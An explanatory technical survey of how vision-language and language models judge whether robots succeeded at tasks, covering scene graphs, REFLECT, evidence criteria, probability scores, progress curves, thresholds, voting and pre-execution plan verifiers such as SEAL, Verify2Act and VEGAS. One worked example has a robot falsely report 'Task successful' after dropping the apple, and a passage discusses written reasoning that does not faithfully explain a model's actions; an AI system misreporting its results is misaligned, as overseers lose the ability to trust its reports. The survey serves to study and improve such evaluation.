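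Force sensors could help with contact, which cameras capture badly. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated or physical gripper on five touch-sensitive tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, 16% with touch signals alone and 30% with both. These results come from controlling a robot, so they are only indirect evidence that touch signals would help a judge. Four of the sources that Navasardyan and colleagues used include force or sound recordings, but in their tests they gave the judges only images and instructions.

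### Scene graphs and captions

A scene graph reduces an image to a list of objects, their states and the relations between them. If the apple is in the bowl, the graph has a node for each and a link labelled "inside". The graph is close in form to a logical criterion, so software or a language model can easily compare them.

*Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with three simpler ways to compare a scene with the expected one. A similarity score between two images changes with irrelevant visual details. A caption is ambiguous. A count of the objects omits their positions, so an apple in the bowl and an apple beside it give the same count.

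The graph can express only the relations its designers included. In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a robot inserts a peg into a hole, and a graph that links the two with "on" instead of "inside" indicates failure. The scene graph in KITE has neither "inside" nor "on top of". It could record that the apple was near the bowl, but the judge would have to work out from the images whether the apple was in the bowl.

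### How REFLECT summarises a run

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) was published when few language models could take images. It converted a robot's whole run into a three-layer text summary so that GPT-4 could look for the cause of a failure.

The first layer covers every frame. An object detector labels the objects in the image, and a depth camera locates each one in three dimensions. Fixed rules then determine which of eight relations hold between objects. For example, an apple counts as inside a bowl if more than half of its measured points lie within the bowl's outer shape. Another model picks each object's state from a list, such as "open" or "closed" for a fridge, and an audio model picks a label for each sound from a list.

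The second layer keeps only the key moments: those at which the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. Software writes each one out in a fixed format. A failed apple run might look like this:

```
00:12  Action: pick up apple.      Apple is inside robot gripper.
00:17  Action: move to bowl.       Nothing is inside robot gripper.
                                   Sound: something drops.
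00:21  Action: put apple in bowl.  Bowl. Nothing is inside robot gripper.
```

The third layer keeps only the observation at the end of each subgoal, which here means the first and last entries.

The software starts with the shortest layer. It gives GPT-4 each subgoal with its final observation, and GPT-4 answers whether the robot achieved it. At the first "no", the software retrieves the second layer up to that time and prompts GPT-4 for the cause of the failure. In Liu and colleagues' main example, a robot reaches the stove at 00:44 without its pot, and the earlier entries show that it dropped the pot at 00:36. If GPT-4 answers "yes" for every subgoal but the task still failed, the software treats the plan as the likely cause and gives GPT-4 the plan, the goal and the final state of the scene. The system used this method to explain a run in which the robot put the pot on the fourth burner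 and turned on the second.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated and 30 real failures. Human raters accepted the explanations for 88% of the simulated execution failures and 84% of the simulated planning failures. For the real arm, they accepted the explanations for 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures. The simulated results are inflated because the system received the true identity and state of every object. Since every run had failed, the tests don't measure how often the system would report a failure in a successful run.

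Without sound, the number of acceptable explanations for the real execution failures fell from 11 to 8, and the number of failures placed at the right time fell from 15 to 11. Removing sound made no difference to the planning failures, as one would expect, since turning on the wrong burner doesn't make an unusual noise. The models are now obsolete and the samples are small, but comparing different summaries of the same runs is still informative.

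### What a summary leaves out

In one of those comparisons, a language model read the first layer and wrote its own summary to replace the second and third. The share of acceptable explanations fell from 88% to 56% for simulated execution failures, and the number fell from 11 of 16 to 6 of 16 for real ones. In one run, a robot had to fetch an egg from a fridge. The model's summary included the robot's attempt to pick up the egg and its empty gripper afterward, but omitted the cause of the failure, which was that the fridge was closed.

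This kind of loss is hard to avoid because a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what went wrong. A closed fridge seems irrelevant until someone asks how the robot could reach the egg. Keeping only the end of each subgoal causes a similar loss. In the apple log, it would remove the entry at 00:17, so a judge would learn that the gripper was empty at the bowl but not that the apple had fallen on the way.

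General captions lose even more detail. For a scene with an apple in a white bowl and an open fridge, an image-captioning model wrote that a robot was holding a bowl in a kitchen. The caption may well be correct, but it doesn't mention the apple, so it can't be used to check anything about it.

Fixed rules also leave things out, but predictably. REFLECT keeps the objects named in the plan and any objects spatially related to them. If the arm knocks a pear to the floor, well away from the apple and the bowl, the pear probably won't appear in the log. The rules can also preserve a fact that is no longer true. REFLECT assumes that nothing moves unless the robot moves it, and it deletes an out-of-view object only if the robot is interacting with it. If the apple rolled out of the bowl and out of view after the arm withdrew, the final state could still show it in the bowl.

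REFLECT's layers let the model retrieve detail that the shorter summary dropped, but only if the first layer recorded it. If the object detector never recognised the pear, it won't appear in any layer. The original video is therefore worth keeping, so that the judge or a person can check it when the text doesn't explain the result.

### When the record doesn't settle the outcome

Sometimes the original video isn't enough either. Chen had one person label 200 clips, each from a different public dataset in the format of LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. In 65 of them, almost a third, the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Another person might have judged some clips differently, and nobody measured how well two labellers would agree.

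According to Chen, an outcome may be unobservable because the object or its destination is out of view, the video ends too soon, or a decisive contact, spill or recovery falls between two frames. If the recording stops while the apple is still rolling around the bowl, no judge can tell from it whether the apple stayed in. Chen leaves the 65 clips with unobservable outcomes out of the accuracy figures, so RoboJev's 93.3% applies only to the remaining 135. A developer who ran the same judge on every clip would also get probabilities for the ambiguous ones, but would have no correct labels to check them against.

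Lack of evidence is also different from evidence of failure. The annotation prompt in *WorldFailBench* (2026) allows the answer "unjudgeable" and includes a note that blur, a limited view or an object out of frame does not by itself mean the robot failed. An apple hidden by the bowl's rim should get "unjudgeable", while an apple visible on the floor at the end should get "failure".

A robot that is still at the table can look again if its first view is unclear. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the system first asks a VLM whether the current view is good enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the VLM chooses a direction, such as left, above or closer, and the robot moves there. This repeats until the view is sufficient or the robot reaches its limit on viewpoints. For an apple behind the rim of a bowl, one look from above would probably be enough.

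## Comparing the evidence with the criteria and giving a verdict

For each criterion, the judge finds the relevant entries in the record of the run and marks the criterion as met, contradicted or not observable. A rule then combines the marks into a verdict. Many models go straight from a video to a single answer without writing these steps down, but a mistake at any step can still make the answer wrong.

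### Marking each criterion

Suppose the apple task has four criteria. The gripper must pick up the apple, the apple must be in the bowl at the end, the gripper must be clear of it, and the pear must still be on the table. The arm drops the apple on the way, and the record looks like this:

```
00:04  Camera:   apple between the fingers, 10 cm above the table
00:07  Gripper:  fingers close from 7 cm apart to 0 cm
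00:07  Sound:    something drops
00:09  Robot:    command "open gripper" completed
00:10  Robot:    "Apple placed in bowl. Task successful."
00:12  Camera:   apple on the table, bowl empty, gripper open, pear out of view
```

| Criterion | Relevant evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper picked up the apple | Camera at 00:04 | Met |
| The apple is in the bowl at the end | Camera at 00:12 | Contradicted |
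| The gripper is clear of the apple | Camera at 00:12 | Met |
| The pear is still on the table | None | Not observable |

Under the usual rule, a run succeeds only if every criterion is met and fails if any is contradicted. If some criteria can't be observed and the rest are met, the verdict is "undetermined". Here the second criterion is contradicted, so the run fails regardless of what happened to the pear.

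Like any tool's own report of success, the robot's message at 00:10 is not evidence that the apple is in the bowl. A careless judge could give the message too much weight because its wording is close to the instruction.

### When the judge has to guess

If the recording had stopped at 00:10, the finger reading would show that the gripper lost the apple, but not whether the apple fell on the table or into the bowl. The second criterion would then be not observable, and the verdict would be undetermined. A judge allowed to answer only yes or no would have to guess. Treating missing evidence as "yes" would pass this failed run, while treating it as "no" would correctly reject this run only by luck and would also reject a run in which the apple reached the bowl and only the pear was out of view.

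The wording of a criterion can reverse the verdict if software converts every "not observable" to "no". When the judge can't see the pear, the run fails on "Is the pear still on the table?" but passes on "Did the pear fall on the floor?" *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a method for learning planning models from a VLM's answers, makes this conversion by treating the VLM's "unknown" as "false". One of its predicates is that a table has no objects on top, so a table the VLM couldn't see would count as not clear. If the predicate were instead that the table has objects on top, the same table would count as clear. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a planner that separates known-true, known-false and unknown, so a closed drawer doesn't have to count as either empty or full.

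Few judges can give a third answer, that the evidence is insufficient. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none had this option. Over a third of the single camera views showed too little to judge the task fully. On views that showed nothing of the task, most evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. General-purpose VLMs that received the whole sequence kept their scores nearly constant, which is closer to the right answer but still doesn't indicate that the task wasn't visible.

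### A judge that cites its records

The judge in *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the item-by-item procedure. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in which a simulated household robot has to act with some social sense, for example by keeping a secret. Code checks whatever can be determined from object positions and the robot's commands. Depending on the check, the condition must hold at the end, at some point, or in every observed state. A language model judges only what depends on the meaning of the robot's words.

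In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave her open notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks the robot to pass it to him. The code check requires the notebook to stay in place throughout, so a robot that moves the notebook and puts it back fails. The language model checks whether the robot explained the conflict and offered an alternative. The episode passes only if the robot meets both criteria.

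The language model judge receives the rubric, the facts of the episode and a single log of speech and actions in order. It is instructed to credit a reply only as a response to earlier events, not to let a later correction erase an earlier mistake, and not to count words that nobody heard as received. For each rubric item, the judge returns true or false with the log records that support its answer, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check those records.

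The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled items, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. It also reproduced every outcome when Kim and colleagues rescored 273 episodes, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. A true-or-false answer is less risky here than with a video because the simulator logs every command and spoken line. On a real table, a judge limited to true or false would have to guess about the pear.

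Kim and colleagues also ask the judge separately whether the robot aimed at the right thing, even if it didn't succeed. In one episode, Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote a suitable reply to Arthur but never issued the command to speak, so he heard nothing, and the model passed on aim but failed the episode. In the same episode, GPT-4o carried out both its commands, but one moved a towel that should have stayed in place, so it failed both the episode and the aim question. Giving two verdicts per run takes more work than giving one, but it separates planning failures from execution failures.

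### Comparing a list of actions with a reference

A judge can also compare the actions a model chose for the robot with a list of correct actions. In *ALRM*, Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026) tested language models that control a robot arm by writing code or calling functions such as `pick` and `place`. For each of 54 instructions, the judge received the instruction, a reference list of actions and the model's list. Some instructions, such as "Move all objects to the basket", allow any order, so a plain text comparison wouldn't work. The judge gave 2 points if the model's list completed every subtask, 1 if it completed at least one, and 0 otherwise.

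The published "success rate" counts each partly solved task as half a success. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code, it solved 25 tasks fully and 29 partly, so its success rate is 73.1%, although it fully solved only 46% of the tasks. For Granite 3.3 8B, the corresponding figures are 53.7% and 19%.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a physical task succeeded. In the scored runs, the software returned placeholder positions and accepted any movement whose parameters had the right format. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues had tested the reference lists in a physics simulator, but the scored runs didn't simulate physics, so no object could slip. The list `pick(apple)`, `place(apple, bowl)` matches its reference perfectly whether the apple ends up in the bowl or falls at 00:07. The match shows that the plan fits the instruction, which is what the researchers set out to measure, but it doesn't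 assess the movements or their result.

### A probability from two tokens

Instead of a yes or no, a judge can return a probability. One way is to ask a model to write a number. RoboJev, Chen's open judge, skips the writing. At the position where the answer would begin, the software reads how strongly the model favours each of two tokens, "true" and "false", and converts these values into a probability:

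```
p(success) = exp((z1 + b1)/T) / [exp((z0 + b0)/T) + exp((z1 + b1)/T)]
```

Here `z1` and `z0` are the model's raw scores, called logits, for "true" and "false". The biases `b1` and `b0` are small constants that shift the balance towards one answer. A temperature `T` below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a temperature above 1 pulls them towards 0.5. The function `exp` raises e, about 2.718, to the given power.

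Chen uses `T = 0.9`, `b1 = −0.00012` and `b0 = +0.00012`. Suppose the logits for an apple video are `z1 = 2.0` and `z0 = 0.2`. The biases are too small to matter, so exp(2.0/0.9) is about 9.23, exp(0.2/0.9) is about 1.25, and p(success) = 9.23/(9.23 + 1.25) = 0.88. With a temperature of 1, p(success) would be 0.86. Changing the temperature never changes which of two videos scores higher, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

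The model produces no text, and an answer takes about a quarter of a second on one H100 GPU. But the formula has no third token for "not observable", so the probabilities of success and failure always add up to 1. A score of 0.5 might mean that the apple is balanced on the rim or that the camera never showed the bowl. It doesn't mean that the task is half done, because an apple halfway to the bowl when the video ends is a failure and should score near 0.

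### Grades and explanations

Some judges try to measure how well a run went. RoboReward, one of the evaluators in Liang and colleagues' tests, grades a finished run from 1 to 5. Others compare two runs and pick the better one, which they can do even if both failed. Liang and colleagues point out that these scores are often all called "reward" although they measure different things. For example, a robot arm that misses the bowl can get a high preference score for dropping its apple closer to the bowl than another arm did, even though it didn't complete the task.

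A grade also needs a description of each level, or at least of some of them. Kim and colleagues' judge rates the robot from 1 to 7 in episodes about emotional support, and its prompt includes example replies that deserve a 1, a 4 and a 6.

A written explanation can make a verdict easier to check if it is specific. A reader can check "The bowl is empty at 00:12" against a particular frame, but "the robot appears to have completed the task" gives them almost nothing to check. Even a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Liang and colleagues tested evaluators that state the current stage of the task before scoring it, and these still reported a setback at about a third of the steps where the task was advancing. Another evaluator, ProcVLM, first lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress from that list. If the list is wrong, the score can rise smoothly while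 the robot works towards the wrong goal.

Reasoning in text can also be slow. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) timed several evaluators on 100 videos that averaged 75 seconds. PRIMO, which reasons in text, took 19.6 hours, while RoboMeter, which doesn't, took 46 seconds. The two models differ in other ways too, so the text reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

### Progress curves

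A progress curve scores the run at every moment instead of once at the end. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws these curves with process reward models, which developers first used to train robots. At each moment, the model estimates how far the task has advanced, from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete). Progress between two moments is the later value minus the earlier one, so the progress over a long stretch always equals the sum of the progress over its parts. Judges that compare each pair of images separately don't guarantee this, and might find progress from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C.

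Suppose the curve for the dropped apple has the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Ji and colleagues define several measures that describe its shape:

- **Max progress** is the highest value, here 0.75.
- **Milestone coverage** is the highest quarter mark reached, here also 0.75.
- **Cumulative regret area** is the average distance below the best value so far. The gaps are 0 at the first four moments and 0.5 at the last two, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17.
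- **Stagnation ratio** is the share of steps with almost no change, here one in five.
- **Path-weighted progress length** compares the net progress with all the movement up and down the curve, then multiplies by the final value. The net progress is 0.25 and the total movement is 1.25, so the result is 0.25 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.05.

The last of these needs care because *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* uses the same name for a different formula. It squares the highest value instead of the final one, which gives 0.75²/1.25 = 0.45 for the same curve. The dropped-apple example therefore scores nine times higher under the new definition.

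These measures can distinguish between policies with the same success rate. On a simulated task of putting coloured blocks in order, neither of two policies, RDT and DP, completed any of its 50 runs. By the judge's estimate, RDT reached the 75% mark in 30% of its runs and DP in 18%. If those estimates are right, they help a developer tell whether failures happen early or late.

Ji and colleagues tested this with 1,800 pairs of images, half showing progress and half showing regression. Robo-Dopamine, the process reward model they used for the block task, gave the right direction for 83% of pairs, compared with 66% for the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took the pairs only from stretches where progress moved clearly in one direction, so this was an easier test than following a whole run.

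On whole runs, setbacks are rare and judges often miss them. Once per second, Liang and colleagues compared the direction of progress each evaluator reported with the true direction, and nine in ten changes were forward. GPT-6.1 Sol did best when it compared two frames at a time, but it caught only 36% of the setbacks, and a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it received the whole sequence, 74% of its reported setbacks were real, but it caught 24% of the actual ones. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Of the nine evaluators whose curves Liang and colleagues plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended higher than before.

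A popular test of progress curves doesn't detect this problem because it measures how well the scores correlate with elapsed time on successful runs. An evaluator that ignored the video and raised its score steadily over time would get a perfect result. The final scores are more useful than the curves. For GPT-6.1 Sol and two other evaluators, the run with the highest final score was the most complete attempt at its task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time.

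### Choosing a threshold

Someone must choose a threshold to turn a probability, grade or curve into a pass or fail. With a calibrated probability, the right threshold is 0.5 if a false success does as much harm as a false failure. Otherwise, the threshold should be the harm from a false success divided by the sum of the two harms. If a dropped apple in the training data does four times as much harm as the loss of a good run, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the run that scored 0.88 still passes.

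A developer might use two thresholds to identify uncertain runs, accepting those that score above 0.9, rejecting those below 0.1 and sending the rest to a person. Chen used these values when labelling training videos with other models, and discarded any video whose average score fell between them. Two thresholds don't fully replace a "not observable" mark, because a judge can give a very high or low score even when the evidence doesn't show what happened.

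The threshold for a grade depends on what the levels mean. Kim and colleagues require at least 5 out of 7 for emotional support because their example of a 4 is a generic reply that moves quickly to advice.

Turning a progress curve into a verdict also requires choosing which point on the curve to use. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* treats a run as successful if its highest value reaches 1, so an apple that lands in the bowl and bounces out could still pass. The resulting success rates for nine policies on real robots differed from the official ones by 1.3 percentage points on average. But those policies succeeded in only about 4% of runs, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been off by about 4 points. False passes and false failures can also cancel out in a policy's overall success rate.

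### Why calibration doesn't travel

Developers calibrate a judge on runs with known outcomes. Chen, for example, chose the temperature that made RoboJev's probabilities best fit a set of validation runs. The temperature then stays fixed even as the robots, cameras and tasks change.

A change in the success rate alone can make the judge's scores miscalibrated. Suppose half the runs in one laboratory succeed, and successes score about 0.8 four times as often as failures do. Then 80% of the runs with that score are successes, so the score is accurate. In a second laboratory, only 10% of runs succeed, so there are nine failures for every success. Even if the judge distinguishes successes from failures as well as before, there are now four successes for every nine failures among runs that score 0.8, so only 31% of them are successes.

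An unfamiliar camera angle can cause further errors by changing the logits themselves. RoboJev's probabilities were much less reliable on unfamiliar robots and in unfamiliar laboratories. Chen recommends labelling some local runs before choosing a threshold.

### When voting helps

Several verdicts can be better than one if the judges make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. On a type of run where each judge is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority lowers accuracy to about 35%, even if their errors are independent.

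Real systems vote in several ways. Kim and colleagues' judge rates each emotional-support conversation five times and takes the median, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues take the majority verdict of three different models, whose biases may differ. The three models' errors probably still overlap, since a run that is hard for one model may well be hard for the others. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges' performance depends strongly on what evidence is needed to determine the outcome.

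The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* asks a vision-language model (VLM) the same yes/no question about one image in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. Voting can correct for a poorly worded question but not for an apple hidden from view, so the system checks the view even when all five answers agree.

The verdict can also depend on whether the judges vote on the whole run or on each criterion. Suppose the apple must be in the bowl and the gripper must have let go of it. One judge thinks only the first criterion is met, another thinks only the second is met, and a third thinks both are. If they vote on the whole run, it fails by two to one. If they vote on each criterion, the run passes because each criterion passes by two to one. When every criterion must be met, voting on the whole run is never more lenient than voting on each criterion.

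## Checking plans and actions before they are carried out

A correct verdict is of limited use if the arm has already knocked the bowl off the table and broken it. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a system that compares each action's result with what the planner expected, and acknowledges that replanning can't undo some actions. Checking beforehand might prevent the damage, but there is no result to examine yet, so the judge has to use the text of the plan, a prediction of what the movements will do, or the current scene.

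A system can check the whole plan before the robot starts, or each action just before the robot carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that checking the whole plan can catch a mistake in the last step early, but only if a complete plan exists. Checking one action at a time suits a robot that decides as it goes, but it can't catch a mistake in a step the robot hasn't chosen yet.

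### Checking a plan as text

The simplest check is to give a language model the goal and a list of steps. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, using TEACh, a dataset of recordings in which people operated a simulated household robot. People pick up things they don't need and forget steps, so the researchers wanted to clean up the recordings before a robot learned from them. A developer could run the same check on a robot's own plan.

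The judge goes through the list, explains what each step is for, marks steps to remove and adds any that are missing. A second model, the planner, edits the list to match. The two repeat this until the judge has no more objections or they reach five rounds. For the apple, the judge's notes might look like this:

```
1. pick up pear         remove: the goal doesn't involve the pear
2. put pear on table    remove: only needed because of step 1
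3. pick up apple        keep
                        missing: put apple in bowl
```

The test set had 1,408 actions from 100 recordings of 15 household tasks, with errors labelled by hand. The table shows each judge's recall and precision in flagging those errors. The ranges for repeated rounds cover four planners.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, repeated rounds | Precision, repeated rounds |
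|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

Hariharan and colleagues report that repeated rounds raised recall by 5–10% with no loss of precision. The average gain in recall was roughly that size, but results varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 and, to a lesser extent, Llama 4 Scout improved on both measures. GPT o4-mini found more errors but also raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek-R1 found no more errors than before. The researchers also report that 96.5% of the lists reached their final form within three rounds. This is weak evidence that the lists were correct, because a list also stops changing when the judge misses the remaining errors.

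The judges were good at catching errors visible in the text, such as switching off a microwave before switching it on, but they often missed when someone picked up an object long before it was needed. The scoring puts contradictions, like the microwave error, under the same "remove" label as redundant steps, so the results don't show how well the judges caught contradictions alone.

One false alarm came from a recording in which the goal was to set the dinner table. The person picked up a plate, put it on the table, then picked up a different plate. A judge marked the second pick-up as redundant. The judge had no image, and the list called both objects "Plate".

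The list of steps for the apple task also leaves out many facts, such as whether the apple is within reach, the bowl is already full, or the gripper is holding something else. If "pick up apple" appears twice in a row, the second may be a mistake, or the apple may have slipped out of the gripper after the first. Newer models would probably catch more of the long-range errors, but better reasoning can't reveal objects that the text doesn't mention, such as a second plate.

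### Matching movements to a stated plan

Checking the text can't help when the arm doesn't follow a correct plan, as happened with the VLA that Wu and colleagues studied. Their remedy, called SEAL, leaves the policy as it is and checks several possible movements before the robot commits to one. For the apple, it would work like this:

1. **Plan.** The policy writes its next step, "pick up the apple".
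2. **Sample.** The policy generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step. It chooses movements partly at random, so some sequences may reach the apple and others the pear. A sequence ends when the policy is ready to write its next step.
3. **Predict.** Each sequence runs in its own copy of a simulator. This happens during sampling, because the policy needs to see the effect of one movement before it can choose the next.
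4. **Verify.** GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, two images of the predicted result and the text of the step. It answers whether the result achieves the step.
5. **Act.** The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves, without waiting for the rest.

Wu and colleagues express the aim as a loss, a quantity to make as small as possible:

```
L_align = −E[ R_align(o, plan) ]
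```

Here `o` is the series of observations that would follow from the movements, and `plan` is the written step. The reward `R_align` measures whether those observations satisfy the step. `E` is the average over the randomness in the policy and in the world. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the loss is the negative of the probability of a match, so lowering the loss makes a match more likely.

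Training the policy directly on this loss would be difficult because the usual methods need to calculate how a small change in a movement changes the reward, which physical contact prevents. The reward also has no known exact formula. SEAL therefore approximates the reward with GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers and searches among samples instead of adjusting the policy.

Sampling several candidates helps a lot if good movements are uncommon but possible. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of picking up the apple, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Sampling more candidates doesn't help if the policy never reaches for the apple.

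The judge's errors also limit how often the robot chooses a correct sequence. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate sequences are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. It would approve 27 correct sequences and 7 incorrect ones, so about 79% of approved sequences would be correct. Since the robot takes the first approved sequence, sampling more of them wouldn't raise that figure.

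### What the tests of SEAL measured

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. These are the average success rates for policies trained on their largest dataset:

| Tasks | Same policy without checking | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
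| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| Thirteen new combinations of known skills | 38% | 53% |

SEAL's gains depended on the policy already having some ability. On two of the thirteen new combinations, the unchecked policy succeeded in 0% and 2% of attempts, and SEAL reached only 4% on each. With the smallest training set, SEAL scored 16% on new combinations, compared with 18% for the unchecked policy.

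These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a real table, because the predictions were perfect. Each prediction was a full run in a copy of the same simulator, and once GPT-4o approved a sequence, the software set every copy to the state in which that run had ended. In effect, the robot had ten attempts at each step and could undo all but one. A real robot would have to predict outcomes with a learned model of how objects move or a simulated copy of its workspace, and either can be wrong about whether the apple slips.

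Computing time averaged 147 milliseconds per movement step with one candidate and 347 milliseconds with ten. These averages understate the delay an observer would see, because each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds and a real arm would have to wait for at least one answer before each part of the plan. GPT-4o also had trouble judging whether the gripper was touching an object, and it was less accurate when something blocked the view.

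### When the plan is wrong

SEAL's judge compares the predicted result with the written step, not with the person's instruction. If the policy writes "pick up the pear" when the person asked for the apple, the judge will approve a sequence that grasps the pear and reject one that grasps the apple. The check then makes the robot more likely to carry out the wrong plan. This rarely mattered on the familiar tasks, where the plans were correct, but the policy is more likely to write a bad plan for a new instruction.

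Even when a written plan matches the robot's movements, it may not be the reason for them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving model that writes its reasoning before it steers. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. The later version often chose better trajectories even where its written reasoning was no better or had become worse. They argue that the reasoning must match the action to be a faithful account of the decision, but that a match is not enough. A stronger test is to change the scene. If the model's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane once someone edits the tree out of the image.

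To catch a bad plan, a system has to compare the plan's predicted result with the goal. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) does this for a real robot arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposes three plans, and a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, works out where each plan would leave the blocks. It predicts a compressed numerical description of the scene instead of a full image. A second network then estimates the probability that the final predicted scene meets the goal, and checks whether the predicted scenes follow plausibly from one another. If no plan passes, GPT-4o revises its proposals up to twice. If there is still no passing plan, the robot carries out the best one anyway.

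With GPT-4o alone, the plan was correct in 56 of 60 attempts and the robot completed the task in 32. With the check, all 60 plans were correct and the robot completed the task in 50. Fixing incorrect plans can explain at most four of the 18 extra successes. The other 14 or more came from fewer slips in grasping and placing, although both systems used the same low-level skills. The check may have led to plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

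A more direct test used 42 real scenes for which Eze and Crick had identified the correct plans. The system ranked a correct plan first in 71% of the scenes using the raw camera image, and in 98% when software first redrew the scene to look like the simulated training data. Random ranking would have done so in about 6%.

The check depends on the quality of the prediction. When Eze and Crick replaced their world model with an earlier one, plans that passed the check succeeded 59% of the time and plans that failed it succeeded 67% of the time, so passing was not a useful sign that a plan would work. Planning with the full system took 24 seconds per call, compared with 3.4 seconds for GPT-4o alone. That delay is acceptable before a long task but slow for a short one, such as putting one apple in a bowl.

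### A verifier trained on invented mistakes

A judge can also compare a proposed action with the instruction without predicting the action's physical result. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) presents VEGAS, a system for simulated household robots that choose among high-level actions such as `navigate(table)` and `pick(apple)`. At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions, each with a short written reason. A second model, the verifier, receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image and one proposal. It writes its own reasoning, then answers yes or no.

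The verifier judges each proposal five times, and the software averages the answers. If `pick(apple)` gets four yeses and `pick(pear)` gets one, they score 0.8 and 0.2, so the robot picks up the apple.

Training such a verifier requires examples of mistakes, but most robot datasets contain only successes. Singhi and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite each successful run as a failed one. It might swap an apple for a banana, put an object on the sofa instead of the bed, or have the robot try to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. It also wrote an explanation and a verdict for every action, and the verifier learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. The training data came from about 4,500 successful runs for one benchmark and 6,500 for the other.

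The policy and the verifier both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM. On LangR, a benchmark of 800 test instructions, the trained verifier raised the average success rate from 65% to 71%. On EB-ALFRED, which has 300 instructions, the rate rose from 44% to 49%. Much of the benefit came from longer or less familiar tasks. For example, success at rearranging three objects rose from 64% to 82%, although training had involved only two. But on EB-ALFRED tasks that identified objects by colour or shape, success fell from 48% to 41%.

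Without the special training, the same model scored 64% on LangR and 44% on EB-ALFRED as a verifier, no better than the policy alone. An untrained Gemma-3-4B also gave no gain on EB-ALFRED, while a trained one raised success from 48% to 51%. Singhi and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models don't work as verifiers here, but they tested only these two small ones. SEAL's gains came from GPT-4o without special training, but GPT-4o is much larger and had an easier task because it could see the predicted result. A current frontier model might do well in VEGAS without special training.

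The small trained verifier also helped much larger policies that it hadn't been used with before. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%, which is useful for developers who can't retrain a large model. As with SEAL, the verifier can choose a good proposal only if there is one among the options. On LangR, o3 judged at least one proposal correct 68% of the time when there were two proposals and 89% of the time when there were ten.

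Removing the verifier's image barely changed the success rate, which stayed at 71% on LangR and fell from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. This is probably because the policy's written reasons already describe the scene. Relying on that description makes the check less independent than it appears. If the policy mistakes the pear for an apple and writes that an apple is in front of it, a verifier without an image could not detect the error.

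In both benchmarks, the robot can carry out any action it chooses, so it never drops the apple during `pick(apple)`. The tests therefore show that VEGAS can prevent planning failures, but not whether it would prevent execution failures. With all 16 proposals, choosing an action took 8 seconds instead of 3, even though the proposals and verdicts were generated in parallel.

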